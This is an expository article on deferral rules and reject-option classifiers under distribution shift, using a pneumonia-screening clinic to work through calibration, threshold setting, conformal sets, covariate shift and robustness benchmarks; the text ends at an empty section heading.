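# Deferral rules under distribution shift: recalibrating a rejector on target data, and how much data that takes

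## What is a deferral rule, and what does it take for granted?

A deferral rule determines which cases a machine-learning classifier answers alone and which go to a person or system better placed to answer. For example, a clinic might use a classifier to screen chest X-rays for pneumonia. The classifier assigns each scan a probability for each possible label, here "pneumonia" and "clear". A second function, the rejector, gives the scan a deferral score. A higher score means the scan is less suitable for the classifier to label alone. Scans that score above a threshold go to a radiologist, known in the literature as the expert. The clinic acts on the classifier's label for all other scans. The score and threshold together make up the deferral rule.

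The expert can be a person or another model. Content moderation teams let a model catch obviously prohibited posts and leave the ambiguous ones to human moderators. Some companies send easy queries to a small AI model and hard ones to a larger, more expensive model. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) treats such a cascade of models as the same mathematical problem as deferral to a human.

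Two rates describe how the combined system performs. The acceptance rate is the share of cases the model answers itself (the deferral rate is one minus this), and the accepted error is the error rate among those cases. A clinic that defers more scans can usually lower its accepted error, but its radiologists then spend more hours reading scans.

### Chow's rule, and the best rule when there is an expert

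The oldest deferral rule sets a penalty for declining to answer and does not include an expert. Chow (1957) worked on machines that read printed characters, and gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. In the simplest version, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and a fixed amount c for a rejection. If the most probable label for a scan has probability p, the average penalty is 1 − p for answering and c for rejecting, so the clinic should answer when p is above 1 − c.

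*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses c = 0.2 as an example. With that value, a model answers "pneumonia" when that label's probability is above 0.8, answers "clear" when it is below 0.2, and rejects everything in between. The decision is the same at 0.88 as at 0.96, so an error in the probability does harm only when it moves a case across a threshold.

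Chow's cost c stands for everything that happens after a rejection, including the mistakes of whoever takes over. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, brought those mistakes into the calculation. They counted one error for each wrong final answer, whether it came from the classifier or the expert, and proved that the best rule defers when the expert's probability of being right on the case is at least as high as the model's highest class probability. Adding a fixed cost c for asking gives the general form:

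defer when P(expert is right | x) − c > max over y of P(y | x)

Here x is the input and y ranges over the labels. Jitkrittum and colleagues showed that if the classifier already exists and is imperfect, the right-hand side becomes the probability that its answer is correct.

Suppose that asking the radiologist has a cost of 0.05. On one scan, the model's highest class probability is 0.85, and the radiologist would be right with probability 0.95. Subtracting the cost leaves 0.90, so the scan should go to the radiologist. On a blurred scan, the model's highest probability is only 0.60, but the radiologist, who sees the same blur, would be right with probability 0.62. Subtracting the cost leaves 0.57, so the clinic should keep the model's answer. Chow's rule with a cost of 0.2 would make the opposite choice on both scans. A wrong choice loses, on average, the gap between the two sides of the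 inequality, so a mistake on a close call does little harm.

A radiologist can be more accurate than even the best possible model that has only the image, because she may know the patient's history. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the problem this creates for deferral. The rejector also receives only the image, so it can use only the radiologist's accuracy averaged over all the histories possible for that image. Even the best possible rejector will therefore send some scans to the wrong reader, unless the patient's history never changes whether the radiologist or the model is more accurate on a given image.

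### Three ways to build the rejector

Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, and the main designs differ in which of them they estimate, and when.

The simplest rule puts a threshold on the model's own confidence, usually its highest class probability. It needs no further training and no record of the expert's answers. Jitkrittum and colleagues worked out when this is enough: ranking cases by the model's confidence must give the same order as ranking them by the model's probability of being right minus the expert's. That holds, for instance, if the expert is equally accurate on every case. It can fail if the expert is a specialist who is good on only some kinds of case, because the rule then defers many cases outside the specialty. Noisy labels also cause problems, because the rule defers cases that nobody can get right.

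Joint training fits the classifier and the rejector together. Mozannar and Sontag added a "defer" output to the classifier's K labels and trained all K + 1 outputs on cases with a known input, true label and expert answer. The training loss favours the true label on every case, and also favours the defer output when the expert was right. They motivated this with a toy example of two groups. The expert classifies the majority group perfectly, but a linear classifier can't separate that group's labels, though it works well on the minority group. A linear classifier trained alone compromises between the groups and probably fits neither. If it is trained jointly with a rejector, it can leave the majority to the expert and fit the minority.

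A post-hoc design keeps the classifier fixed and fits the rejector afterwards. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, gave a practical reason for this: retraining a modern pretrained model can be prohibitively expensive. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022), in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave a statistical one. They found that the existing joint losses underfit when asking the expert carried a fixed cost, because the losses in effect partly rewarded wrong labels. In a test with a small image classifier that deferred to a larger one, the small model's training accuracy fell as the cost rose. They proposed either estimating the class probabilities and the expert's error rate once, after which any cost can go into the formula, or freezing the classifier's label outputs and training only the defer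 output.

The inputs to a rejector also affect which cases it can catch. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity, where the classes overlap or the model is too simple for the pattern, from novelty, where a case is unlike anything in the training data. A rejector that uses the classifier's output can catch ambiguous cases, while one that filters cases before they reach the classifier typically catches only novel ones.

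### Calibration

Most of these rules compare estimated probabilities, so it matters whether the estimates are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the predicted outcomes occur. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) gives the example of a system that estimates a 70% chance that the expert is right. If that estimate is calibrated, the expert should be right in about 70 out of 100 such cases. The same definition applies to the classifier's confidence in its own answers.

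Expected calibration error summarizes the shortfall in one number. It is the absolute gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy at that confidence, averaged over all cases. With limited data, analysts group cases into bins of similar confidence. Suppose one bin holds 600 scans with an average confidence of 0.95, and the model is right on 90% of them. Another holds 400 scans with an average confidence of 0.70, and the model is right on 68%. The expected calibration error is then 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.038.

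Joint training does not guarantee calibration. Verma and Nalisnick used CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% on the rest. Under Mozannar and Sontag's loss, the estimated probability that the expert was right exceeded one for 39.4% of the test images. With those values capped at one, the expected calibration error was 7.58%. An alternative loss that trains a separate yes-or-no output for each label and for the expert reduced the error to 3.01%.

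A low calibration error is not enough for good deferral. If 10% of the clinic's patients have pneumonia, a model that assigns every scan a 10% probability is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it doesn't rank cases by how suitable they are for the model to answer. Nalisnick and colleagues specified that the rejector must be calibrated within groups of cases fine enough to separate those where the expert is better from those where the model is. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that when the probability estimates contain errors, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections, and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

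### Setting the threshold

A clinic may know what a deferral costs, how many scans its radiologists can read, or how many errors it will tolerate among the scans the model answers. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that all three starting points lead to the same form of rule, differing only in the threshold. The model answers cases whose probability of error is below the threshold and rejects those above it (cases exactly at the threshold may need a coin toss).

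Take ten scans on which the model's probabilities of error are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.45.

| What the clinic fixes | Scans the model answers | Expected accepted error | What the threshold depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cost of 0.10 per deferral | 5 | 3.8% | The cost alone |
| A deferral budget of 30% | 7 | 7.3% | The mix of scans |
| An accepted error of at most 6% | 6 | 5.2% | The mix of scans and their labels |

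With a fixed cost, the threshold on the probability of error equals the cost. A budget suits a clinic that cannot assign a cost to a deferral but has limited capacity in its reading room, a case that *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) traces back to Chow's work of 1957. The clinic then needs a sample of scans, but no labels, to find where the riskiest 30% begin. A limit on accepted error is the most demanding, because the clinic must know how often the model is wrong on the scans it answers, which usually takes labelled cases to check. The threshold can also be well above the limit. In the example, the model answers a scan with a 12% probability of error under a 6% limit, because the safer scans bring the average down.

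### Conformal sets

Split conformal prediction sets a threshold without assuming that the model's probabilities are accurate. It uses a calibration set of n labelled cases that the developers kept out of training. For each case they compute a score, commonly one minus the probability that the model gave to the true label, so a high score marks a case the model handled badly. They then take the k-th smallest score, q, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the miss rate they will accept. For a new scan, the prediction set contains every label whose score, computed the same way, is at most q.

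With 99 calibration scans and α = 0.1, k is 90, so q is the 90th smallest score. With only 8 scans, k would be 9, but there is no 9th score, so the method has to put every label in every set.

The set is guaranteed to contain the true label with probability at least 1 − α, provided the new scan's true score is equally likely to have any rank among all n + 1 scores. The chance that it is among the lowest k is then k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. This probability, called the set coverage, does not depend on how good the classifier is, although a poor classifier will produce large sets.

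Under the resulting deferral rule, the model answers only if the set holds exactly one label. If the set is empty or holds several labels, the case goes to the expert. With two labels, this amounts to a confidence threshold determined by q. Accuracy on the accepted cases can be lower than set coverage. Suppose that out of 100 scans, 60 get a single label and 40 get both. A set with both labels always contains the true label, so if coverage is exactly 90%, all ten misses fall among the 60 scans the model answers. The error rate on those scans is then 16.7%, not 10%.

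### Exchangeability and the kinds of shift

The counting argument requires the calibration cases and the future case to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint probability. Independent draws from one unchanging distribution are exchangeable. If every calibration scan came from one hospital and the new scan comes from another, the new score may no longer be equally likely to fall at any rank among the calibration scores. The other thresholds depend on a similar assumption, because a clinic that tunes a budget or an error limit on last year's scans expects this year's scans to resemble them.

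Developers build a system on data from the source distribution, and the system is used on data from the target distribution. When the two differ, exchangeability generally fails, and how it fails depends on what has changed.

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, while the probability of each label given the input stays the same. For example, a clinic that starts screening nursing home residents will receive more scans of elderly lungs, but the probability of pneumonia given any particular scan does not change.

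Under label shift, the frequency of the labels changes, but the appearance of cases within each label does not. A standard example is a pneumonia outbreak, in which more patients are ill but ill patients' lungs look the same as before. The probability that a given scan indicates pneumonia still changes. Suppose a certain shadow is nine times as common in ill patients as in healthy ones. If one patient in ten is ill, a patient whose scan shows that shadow has a 50% chance of having pneumonia. If one in four is ill, the chance is 75%.

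A change in the labelling rule, which many authors call concept shift, alters the probability of each label given the input, even if the scans and their mix stay the same. For example, doctors might follow a new guideline and record as pneumonia a faint pattern that they used to record as clear.

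## Why does covariate shift make a deferral rule fail?

Covariate shift alone does not change the best deferral rule. That rule defers an input when the expert's probability of being right on it, minus a penalty for deferring, exceeds the model's. Covariate shift changes how often each input appears but not its label probabilities, so if the expert's accuracy on each input also stays the same, neither side of the comparison changes. For example, a scan that should have gone to a radiologist last year should still go to one this year, even if such scans are now more common.

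*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) studies the opposite case, in which an expert tires over a working day while the patients stay the same. The best rule then changes only because the expert's accuracy on a given input changes. Neither the paper's formula nor Chow's rule includes how common each input is.

A clinic that knew every probability exactly and had assigned a penalty to each deferral could therefore keep its rule when its patient population changed. Real clinics estimate the probabilities from source data, and many set the threshold to meet a deferral budget or an error limit. Covariate shift can make those estimates less accurate and cause the threshold to miss its target.

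### How a change of mix raises the accepted error

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, write the two rates of a deferral rule as averages over the target inputs. Let e(x) be the probability that the model is wrong on input x, and let a(x) be 1 if the rule answers x and 0 if it defers. Then:

acceptance rate = average of a(x)

accepted error = average of a(x) · e(x) ÷ average of a(x)

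If the model and the rule stay fixed, covariate shift changes only how much weight each input carries in the averages, leaving a(x) and e(x) unchanged.

Suppose the clinic's scans are either clear or blurred. The model gives high confidence to 80% of clear scans and is right on 98% of those. It gives high confidence to 60% of blurred scans and is right on only 80% of those. Under the rule, the model answers the high-confidence scans and defers the rest. When the developers built the system, 90% of scans were clear. The clinic then starts to receive scans from a mobile X-ray unit, and now only half of all its scans are clear. The table shows the results for 10,000 scans under each mix.

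| | 90% clear | 50% clear |
|---|---|---|
| Clear scans answered | 7,200 of 9,000 | 4,000 of 5,000 |
| Blurred scans answered | 600 of 1,000 | 3,000 of 5,000 |
| Wrong answers on clear scans | 144 | 80 |
| Wrong answers on blurred scans | 120 | 600 |
| Acceptance rate | 78% | 70% |
| Accepted error | 264 ÷ 7,800 = 3.4% | 680 ÷ 7,000 = 9.7% |

The rule now defers 30% of scans instead of 22%, an increase that a busy reading room might attribute to normal monthly variation. But the error rate on accepted scans has nearly tripled, and blurred scans now make up 43% of the scans the model answers, up from 8%.

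Covariate shift can also lower the accepted error. If every scan were clear, the rule would answer 80% of them and the accepted error would fall to 2%. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) warn in *Calibrated Selective Classification* that a shift in the inputs is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in accuracy.

In the example, suppose a deferral counts as 0.10 errors, including any mistakes the radiologist makes. A high-confidence blurred scan has a 20% chance of a wrong answer, so the best rule defers it under either mix. The clinic's rule answers it, which adds 0.10 errors on average compared with deferring. In 10,000 scans, this happens 600 times under the old mix and 3,000 times under the new one, adding the equivalent of 60 and 300 errors respectively. The clinic's rule was already wrong for these scans under the old mix, and the shift made them five times as common.

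A rise in accepted error can come from classifier error, miscalibration, a misplaced threshold or a worse ranking. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) similarly split the gap between a rejector and a perfect one into several terms. They note that the terms can interact and that a shift typically damages calibration and ranking together. Each fault still shows up in a different measurement.

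### Classifier error

A fixed classifier gives the same answer to the same image everywhere, so covariate shift can't make it worse on any particular image. The shift can only lower its overall accuracy by bringing in more of the images the classifier already handled poorly. Some of these are hard for any model because blur hides the detail that separates ill patients from healthy ones. Others are hard for this classifier because the source data had few scans like them.

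How much thin data matters depends on the model. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, analysed ordinary maximum-likelihood training on n source cases. They assumed that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the true label probabilities. With enough source data, the excess loss on the target, which measures how far the estimated probabilities are from the true ones, is then at most of the order of

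Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) ÷ n

Here I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices of the source and target. They describe how precisely cases from each distribution would determine the model's parameters. The trace, Tr, grows when performance on the target depends on parameters that the source data determine poorly.

In a toy model with one parameter for clear scans and one for blurred scans, the trace is each group's target share divided by its source share, summed over the two groups. Without a shift, the trace is 1 + 1 = 2. If clear scans fall from 90% to 50%, the trace becomes 0.5/0.9 + 0.5/0.1, or about 5.6, so the clinic would need 2.8 times as many source scans for the same bound. Ge and colleagues also proved that, under their assumptions, no other way of learning from the source labels improves on this by more than a constant factor.

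If no setting of the parameters fits the true relationship everywhere, training accepts errors in some regions to reduce them in others, depending on how common each region is in the source data. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) points out that the best fit to the source can then differ drastically from the best fit to the target. More source data won't help, because it only brings the model closer to the best fit to the source.

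Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, illustrated this with a simulated disease that becomes more common with age. They trained classifiers on a younger population and tested them on an older one. A linear classifier did poorly on the older patients, while a flexible one learned a boundary that worked at both ages. This counts against the common belief that simple models are safer under shift. Ge and colleagues argue that today's large models are flexible enough to nearly meet their assumption. A flexible model still needs some source cases in each region to learn from.

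The classifier's error rate over all target cases, before any deferral, limits how far a rejector can reduce the error rate on accepted cases. Suppose the classifier is right on 85% of target cases and the clinic wants it to answer 90% of them. The error rate on accepted cases is then at least 5/90, or 5.6%, even if the rejector ranks every correct answer ahead of every wrong one. This follows from the upper bound on accuracy that Rabanser and Papernot use.

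### Miscalibration

Suppose the model in the clear-and-blurred example assigns a confidence of 0.966 to every high-confidence scan. Under the old mix this score is calibrated, because the model is right on 96.6% of those scans. Under the new mix it is right on only 90.3% of them. The model's accuracy on any individual scan hasn't changed. But calibration compares a score with the average accuracy over all the inputs that receive it, and that average depends on the mix.

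For a rule that uses only the score, the shift is therefore no longer a pure covariate shift, because the probability of a correct answer given the score has changed, even though the probability given the image has not. With a deferral cost of 0.05, the clinic should answer the high-confidence group under the old mix, where 3.4% of the answers are wrong, and defer the whole group under the new mix, where 9.7% are wrong. A rejector that could detect blur would answer the clear scans in that group and defer the blurred ones under both mixes.

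Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, proved that a model's highest class probability is an optimal score if it equals the probability that the answer is correct for every input. This is a much stronger requirement than ordinary calibration. The score of 0.966 is calibrated on the source even though it is too low for every clear scan in the group and far too high for every blurred one. Fisch and colleagues caution that models that are well calibrated on their own domain can be considerably miscalibrated on another.

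Miscalibration shows up as a higher calibration error on labelled target cases, and the harm it does depends on how the deferral threshold is set. If all the confidences are too high but still rank the cases correctly, a clinic that always defers its least confident 30% is unaffected, while a clinic that defers cases below a fixed confidence will defer too few.

### A misplaced threshold

If the clinic chose its threshold to meet a budget or an error limit, covariate shift can make that threshold wrong even when the probabilities are perfect. Franc and colleagues showed that both kinds of threshold depend on how common each input is.

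Each of the ten error probabilities from the earlier example (0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.45) now belongs to a kind of scan that makes up 10% of the source. On the target, the five safest kinds fall to 5% each and the five riskiest rise to 15% each. The clinic knows all ten probabilities exactly and keeps its old threshold.

| What the clinic fixed | Deferral rate, source → target | Accepted error, source → target | Where the threshold should now be |
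|---|---|---|---|
| A cost of 0.10 per deferral | 50% → 75% | 3.8% → 3.8% | Where it was |
| A deferral budget of 30% | 30% → 45% | 7.3% → 10.5% | Higher |
| An accepted error of at most 6% | 40% → 60% | 5.2% → 6.9% | Lower |

The first clinic's rule is still the best one for its fixed cost, although it now sends three in four scans to the radiologists. Its accepted error stays at 3.8% only because the five safest kinds of scan remain equally common relative to one another. The other two clinics miss their targets, and their thresholds have to move in opposite directions. To meet its budget again, the second clinic must let the model answer scans on which it has a 30% chance of error, which raises the accepted error to 14.6%. The third must defer about two in five of the scans on which the model has a 12% chance of error, which adds still more to its radiologists' work.

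When the threshold is misplaced, the deferral rate or the error rate on accepted cases misses its target, even though confidence still matches accuracy. The clinic can check the deferral rate without labels, but a steady deferral rate doesn't mean the error rate on accepted cases is steady.

Covariate shift can also lower the acceptance rate with little change in the accepted error. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) tested a system that answers questions about videos, at one fixed threshold. Cutting the input from 18 frames to 6 lowered the acceptance rate from 87.7% to 78.7%, while the accepted error rose only from 17.9% to 18.2%. The extra deferrals would have been a problem for an operator with a deferral budget, but not for one with an error target. The system answered only about 250 questions in each condition, so the test could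 easily have missed a change of two or three percentage points in the error.

### A worse ranking

Resetting the threshold can't help a clinic whose rejector puts cases in the wrong order. Heng and Soh showed that the best order ranks inputs by a likelihood ratio: how common an input is among the model's correct answers, divided by how common it is among its wrong ones. Bayes' rule turns this ratio into

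P(right | x) ÷ P(wrong | x) × a constant

The overall frequency of the input cancels out, so the best order survives covariate shift.

The shift also leaves a fixed rejector's ordering of images unchanged, so if it wrongly ranks one image ahead of another on the source, it will do the same on the target. The shift does change how often such misranked images appear. Rabanser and Papernot define ranking error at a given acceptance rate as the accuracy on the cases the best ordering would accept, minus the accuracy on the cases the rejector accepts.

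Suppose the model is right on 90% of the low-confidence clear scans and on fewer than 80% of the low-confidence blurred ones. The rejector then wrongly ranks the high-confidence blurred scans, where the model is right 80% of the time, ahead of the low-confidence clear ones. Under the old mix, the best order would replace 600 of the accepted scans in every 10,000 scans and lower the accepted error from 3.4% to 2.6%. Under the new mix, it would replace 1,000 and lower the error from 9.7% to 8.3%. The ranking error therefore grows from 0.8 to 1.4 percentage points. Most of the rise in accepted error would remain even with the best order, because half the scans are now blurred and the rule still accepts 70% of all scans.

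A separately trained rejector adds its own estimation errors, since it also learns from source data. Soen and colleagues trained and tested their rejectors on the same distribution, and acknowledge that a shift could cause a non-trivial drop in performance. Jitkrittum and colleagues found that even without a shift, a rejector with hidden layers of only 64 and 16 units could severely overfit its training cases.

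To isolate a ranking problem, an analyst has to hold the acceptance rate fixed and ask whether a different set of accepted cases would have contained fewer errors. Rescaling the scores without changing their order doesn't affect the answer because, as Rabanser and Papernot point out, the rule still accepts the same cases at a given acceptance rate.

### When the model's confidence gives the right order

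When a system can defer to an expert, a score can rank the model's own errors perfectly and still lead the system to defer the wrong cases. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that this cannot happen if the model's confidence puts cases in the same order as its advantage over the expert. Under that condition, a threshold on the model's true probability of being right gives the same trade-off between accuracy and deferral rate as the best rule.

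The condition doesn't depend on how often each input occurs, so if it holds for every possible input, covariate shift can't break it. But it may fail only on inputs that are rare in the source data, and tests on that data would then barely detect the failure.

In the first section's example, the model had a 0.85 probability of being right on one scan and the radiologist 0.95. On the other scan, which was blurred, the model had 0.60 and the radiologist 0.62. A rule based on the model's confidence defers the blurred scan first, although deferring the other one raises the probability of a correct answer by five times as much. This wastes little of the radiologists' time while blurred scans are rare, but it could use up much of a limited budget once half the scans are blurred.

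Jitkrittum and colleagues tested three situations in which a deferral rule based on the smaller model's confidence can fail. In the first, a small general image classifier deferred to a larger model trained on every dog picture in ImageNet and a varying fraction of the other pictures. When the larger model had trained on all the other pictures, the confidence rule was highly competitive. When the fraction fell to 4% or 2%, the rule fell behind one that also used the larger model's confidence, because it kept sending non-dog pictures to a model specialized in dogs. In the second test, the researchers gave random labels to the training images of 10 or 25 classes out of 100. The confidence rule then deferred many images that the larger model could not classify either.

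The third test concerned distribution shift, but the paper describes the shift as a change in the label probabilities given the input. The researchers trained both models on 100 classes of small photographs, with 500 images for each common class and 50 for each rare one, and tested them on equal numbers from every class. The larger model was better on the rare classes, so a rejector that had learned where the larger model was right and the smaller one wrong beat confidence-based deferral, more clearly when more classes were rare. The class frequencies differ between training and testing, so this is label shift by construction. It still has some bearing on covariate shift, because when an image's label is unambiguous, a change in class frequencies alters only the mix of inputs.

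Liu and colleagues overstate this work when they cite it as proof that confidence-based deferral fails under shift. Its theorem gives a condition under which confidence-based deferral succeeds, and its evidence on shift is an experiment with altered class frequencies.

Authors also define covariate shift differently. Heng and Soh use the term whenever the inputs change but the set of possible labels doesn't, as when a model trained on photographs of cats is applied to paintings of cats. Their definition doesn't require the label probabilities for each input to stay the same.

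Dockès and colleagues show how easily those probabilities can change, using a simulated model that estimates tumour volume from contrast-enhanced CT scans. If the developers discard noisy images, only the mix of images changes. If patients who received a low dose of contrast agent are less likely to enter the source data, the relation between image and tumour also changes, because the image values depend on both the tumour and the dose. A clinic in the second situation can't rely on the argument that opened this section, and even its best fixed-cost rule may have to change.

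## How is reliability measured as the shift grows?

To measure how reliable a deferral rule remains as the shift grows, researchers need test sets that differ more and more from the source data. They either corrupt source images by increasing amounts or collect cases from other hospitals, cameras or years.

### Graded corruption

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard corrupted test sets. ImageNet-C takes the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and applies 15 types of corruption at five severities each. The corruptions include snow, fog, pixelation and several kinds of noise and blur. CIFAR-10-C does the same for the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Researchers are supposed to test on these corruptions but not train on them.

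The main advantage is that every severity uses the same photographs and labels, so if a rule's error rate on the photographs it accepts rises, the corruption caused the increase. Researchers can also see at which severity a rule starts to fail.

But a severity number is only a setting in the corruption software. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, measured how much each setting changes an image, using a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels that falls as distortion increases. At severity 1, spatter on the lens scored 38.7 dB and frost scored 12.4 dB, so frost caused roughly 400 times as much squared pixel error. A higher severity can also distort the image less. Elastic transform, which stretches and squeezes small regions of the image, scored 12.8 dB at severity 2 and 18.7 dB at severity 3.

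Pixel distortion doesn't measure difficulty either. At severity 5, the brightness corruption changes pixels more than fog does (9.4 dB against 11.8 dB), yet Hendrycks and Dietterich note that fog more often obscures what the photograph shows. In *SwordBench* (2026), the accuracy of the image model CLIP began to fall visibly at severity 3 under one type of noise but only at severity 4 under another.

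All these figures compare an image with its own clean version, but a shift is a change in a whole distribution. Suppose one in ten scans at one clinic is badly blurred, while every scan at another is slightly blurred. No severity level describes the difference between the two clinics. A distance between distributions has to account for both how many images change and how much each one changes. Rabanser and Papernot bound the damage from a shift using such a distance, defined as the largest difference between the source and target averages of any function in a chosen set. A graph of error against severity doesn't have such a distance on its horizontal axis, so its slope doesn't show how much a rule deteriorates per unit of shift.

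The choice of corruptions matters too. Rabanser and Papernot pooled all 15 types into one test set per severity, which gives a single scale but can hide a type on which the rule fails badly. According to *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021), two corruptions overlap if networks that resist one also tend to resist the other. ImageNet-C includes four kinds of blur, and if these overlap, an average over all types counts the same weakness several times. The five fixed severity settings can also miss the mildest and most extreme cases. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) reports that none of ImageNet-C's images with defocus blur have a visual change below 0.2 or above 0.8 on that paper's scale.

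### Natural shifts

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known collection of natural shifts. One of its ten datasets, Camelyon17, contains tissue slides from five hospitals. Researchers train a model to find tumours on slides from some of the hospitals and test it on slides from another. Other datasets test wildlife recognition on photos from new cameras, satellite-image classification on images from later years, and sentiment analysis on reviews by new users. None of the ten changes the human language of the inputs, so testing that shift requires other data.

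Koh and colleagues describe each dataset as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals or regions. In some datasets, the test domains don't appear in the training set. In others, the training and test sets share domains but in different proportions, as when the clinic's share of clear scans fell from 90% to 50%.

A natural test set shows whether a rule fails under a change that actually occurs. Corruption tests can predict this poorly. Koh and colleagues cite models that were robust to image corruption but not to a change of dataset, and a training method that helped on ordinary photographs but consistently hurt performance on satellite images. But they also cite a case where adding artificial blur to the training images improved performance on real blurry photographs.

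Natural shifts are harder to interpret. A new hospital may have different patients, equipment and labelling habits, so a failure there doesn't show that covariate shift was the cause. Shifts between hospitals also have no natural order from mild to severe. Researchers can create one by mixing cases from the source hospital and the new hospital in known proportions, for example with 10%, 50% and 100% of the slides from the new one. This scale measures a change in the distribution, but only between those two hospitals.

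WILDS also can't show how often natural shifts lower performance, because Koh and colleagues included only shifts that lowered it substantially. They left out several others, including changes of location in driving images and changes of user and year in Yelp reviews, because the drop was too small.

### Error and deferral at a frozen threshold

The most direct test is to keep the source threshold and measure the accepted error and the deferral rate on target cases. This shows what will happen if the clinic changes nothing. Both numbers are needed because a rule can keep its accepted error low by deferring almost every case.

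*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) adds a related quantity called generalized risk, which is the share of all incoming cases that the model accepts and gets wrong. It equals the accepted error multiplied by the acceptance rate. In the example of clear and blurred scans, the accepted error rose from 3.4% to 9.7%, while the generalized risk rose from 2.6% to 6.8%. The accepted error matters more to a patient who has just received the model's answer, and the generalized risk matters more to a manager who wants to know how many undetected mistakes to expect in the next thousand scans.

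A test should also report the values on the source data, because one model can have the lower error after the shift while another has the smaller rise in error. Hendrycks and Dietterich compared ResNet-50 with the older AlexNet. Averaged over the corruption types, ResNet-50's error on corrupted images was 77% of AlexNet's, but its increase in error from clean to corrupted images was 105% of AlexNet's. Most of ResNet-50's advantage on corrupted images came from its greater accuracy on clean ones.

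### The error curve and the perfect ranking

A frozen threshold tests one setting of the rule. To test the rejector at every setting, researchers move the threshold across its whole range and plot the accepted error against the acceptance rate. Suppose a model is right on 800 of 1,000 target scans, and its rejector gives these results:

| Acceptance rate | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted error | Accepted error with a perfect ranking | Gap (points) |
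|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 6.0% | 0% | 6.0 |
| 65% | 65 | 10.0% | 0% | 10.0 |
| 75% | 91 | 12.1% | 0% | 12.1 |
| 80% | 104 | 13.0% | 0% | 13.0 |
| 90% | 144 | 16.0% | 11.1% | 4.9 |
| 100% | 200 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 0 |

A perfect ranking places all 800 right answers ahead of all 200 wrong ones, so the model makes no errors on accepted scans up to 80% acceptance. At 90%, the model has to answer 100 of the scans it gets wrong, so the accepted error is 100/900, or 11.1%. At 100%, the accepted error is 20% for any ranking.

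The gap between the two error columns shows how much a better ranking could reduce the error without any change to the classifier. Under shift, this separates part of the damage to the ranking from the loss of accuracy. If the model had been right on 90% of the scans, a perfect ranking would have made no errors at 90% acceptance. The 11.1% in the table therefore comes from the classifier's lower accuracy, and a better ranking could remove at most the remaining 4.9 points. Even this overstates what a real rejector could gain, because the perfect ranking uses knowledge of which predictions are wrong. If two identical-looking scans have different labels, no score based on the image can rank the right answer ahead of the wrong one.

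The area under the curve summarizes it in one number, which Franc and colleagues interpret as the expected accepted error when the acceptance rate is picked uniformly at random. In the example, a random ranking has an accepted error of 0.20 at every acceptance rate, so its area is also 0.20. The perfect ranking's area is 0.021.

*Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) proposed subtracting the perfect ranking's area from the rejector's, so that the result would measure only ranking quality. This difference, called the excess area, equals the gap averaged over all acceptance rates. But Traub and colleagues point out that it still depends on accuracy. With a random ranking, the excess area is 0.095 if the model is right on 90% of cases and 0.179 if it is right on 80%. A shift that caused this drop in accuracy would nearly double the excess area, even though the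 ranking stayed random.

A measure that avoids this is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one, whatever the accuracy. But it doesn't account for the classifier's error rate, so it can't show whether the whole system is safe to use.

Traub and colleagues also criticize the ordinary area for giving too much weight to errors at high confidence. Suppose a model answers ten cases and gets one wrong. If that case moves from first to second place in the confidence ranking, the area falls by 0.1. If it moves from ninth to tenth, the area falls by only 0.011. They propose plotting the generalized risk instead, so that the area falls by 0.01 in both cases. When they compared 13 ways of scoring confidence on six datasets, switching to the generalized risk substantially changed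 the order of the methods on five of them. A claim that one rejector is better than another may therefore depend on which area the researchers used.

Any such area averages over acceptance rates that a particular clinic would never choose. It also doesn't show whether the threshold is misplaced, because it depends only on the order of the cases and on which answers are wrong.

### Expert accuracy and worst-group error

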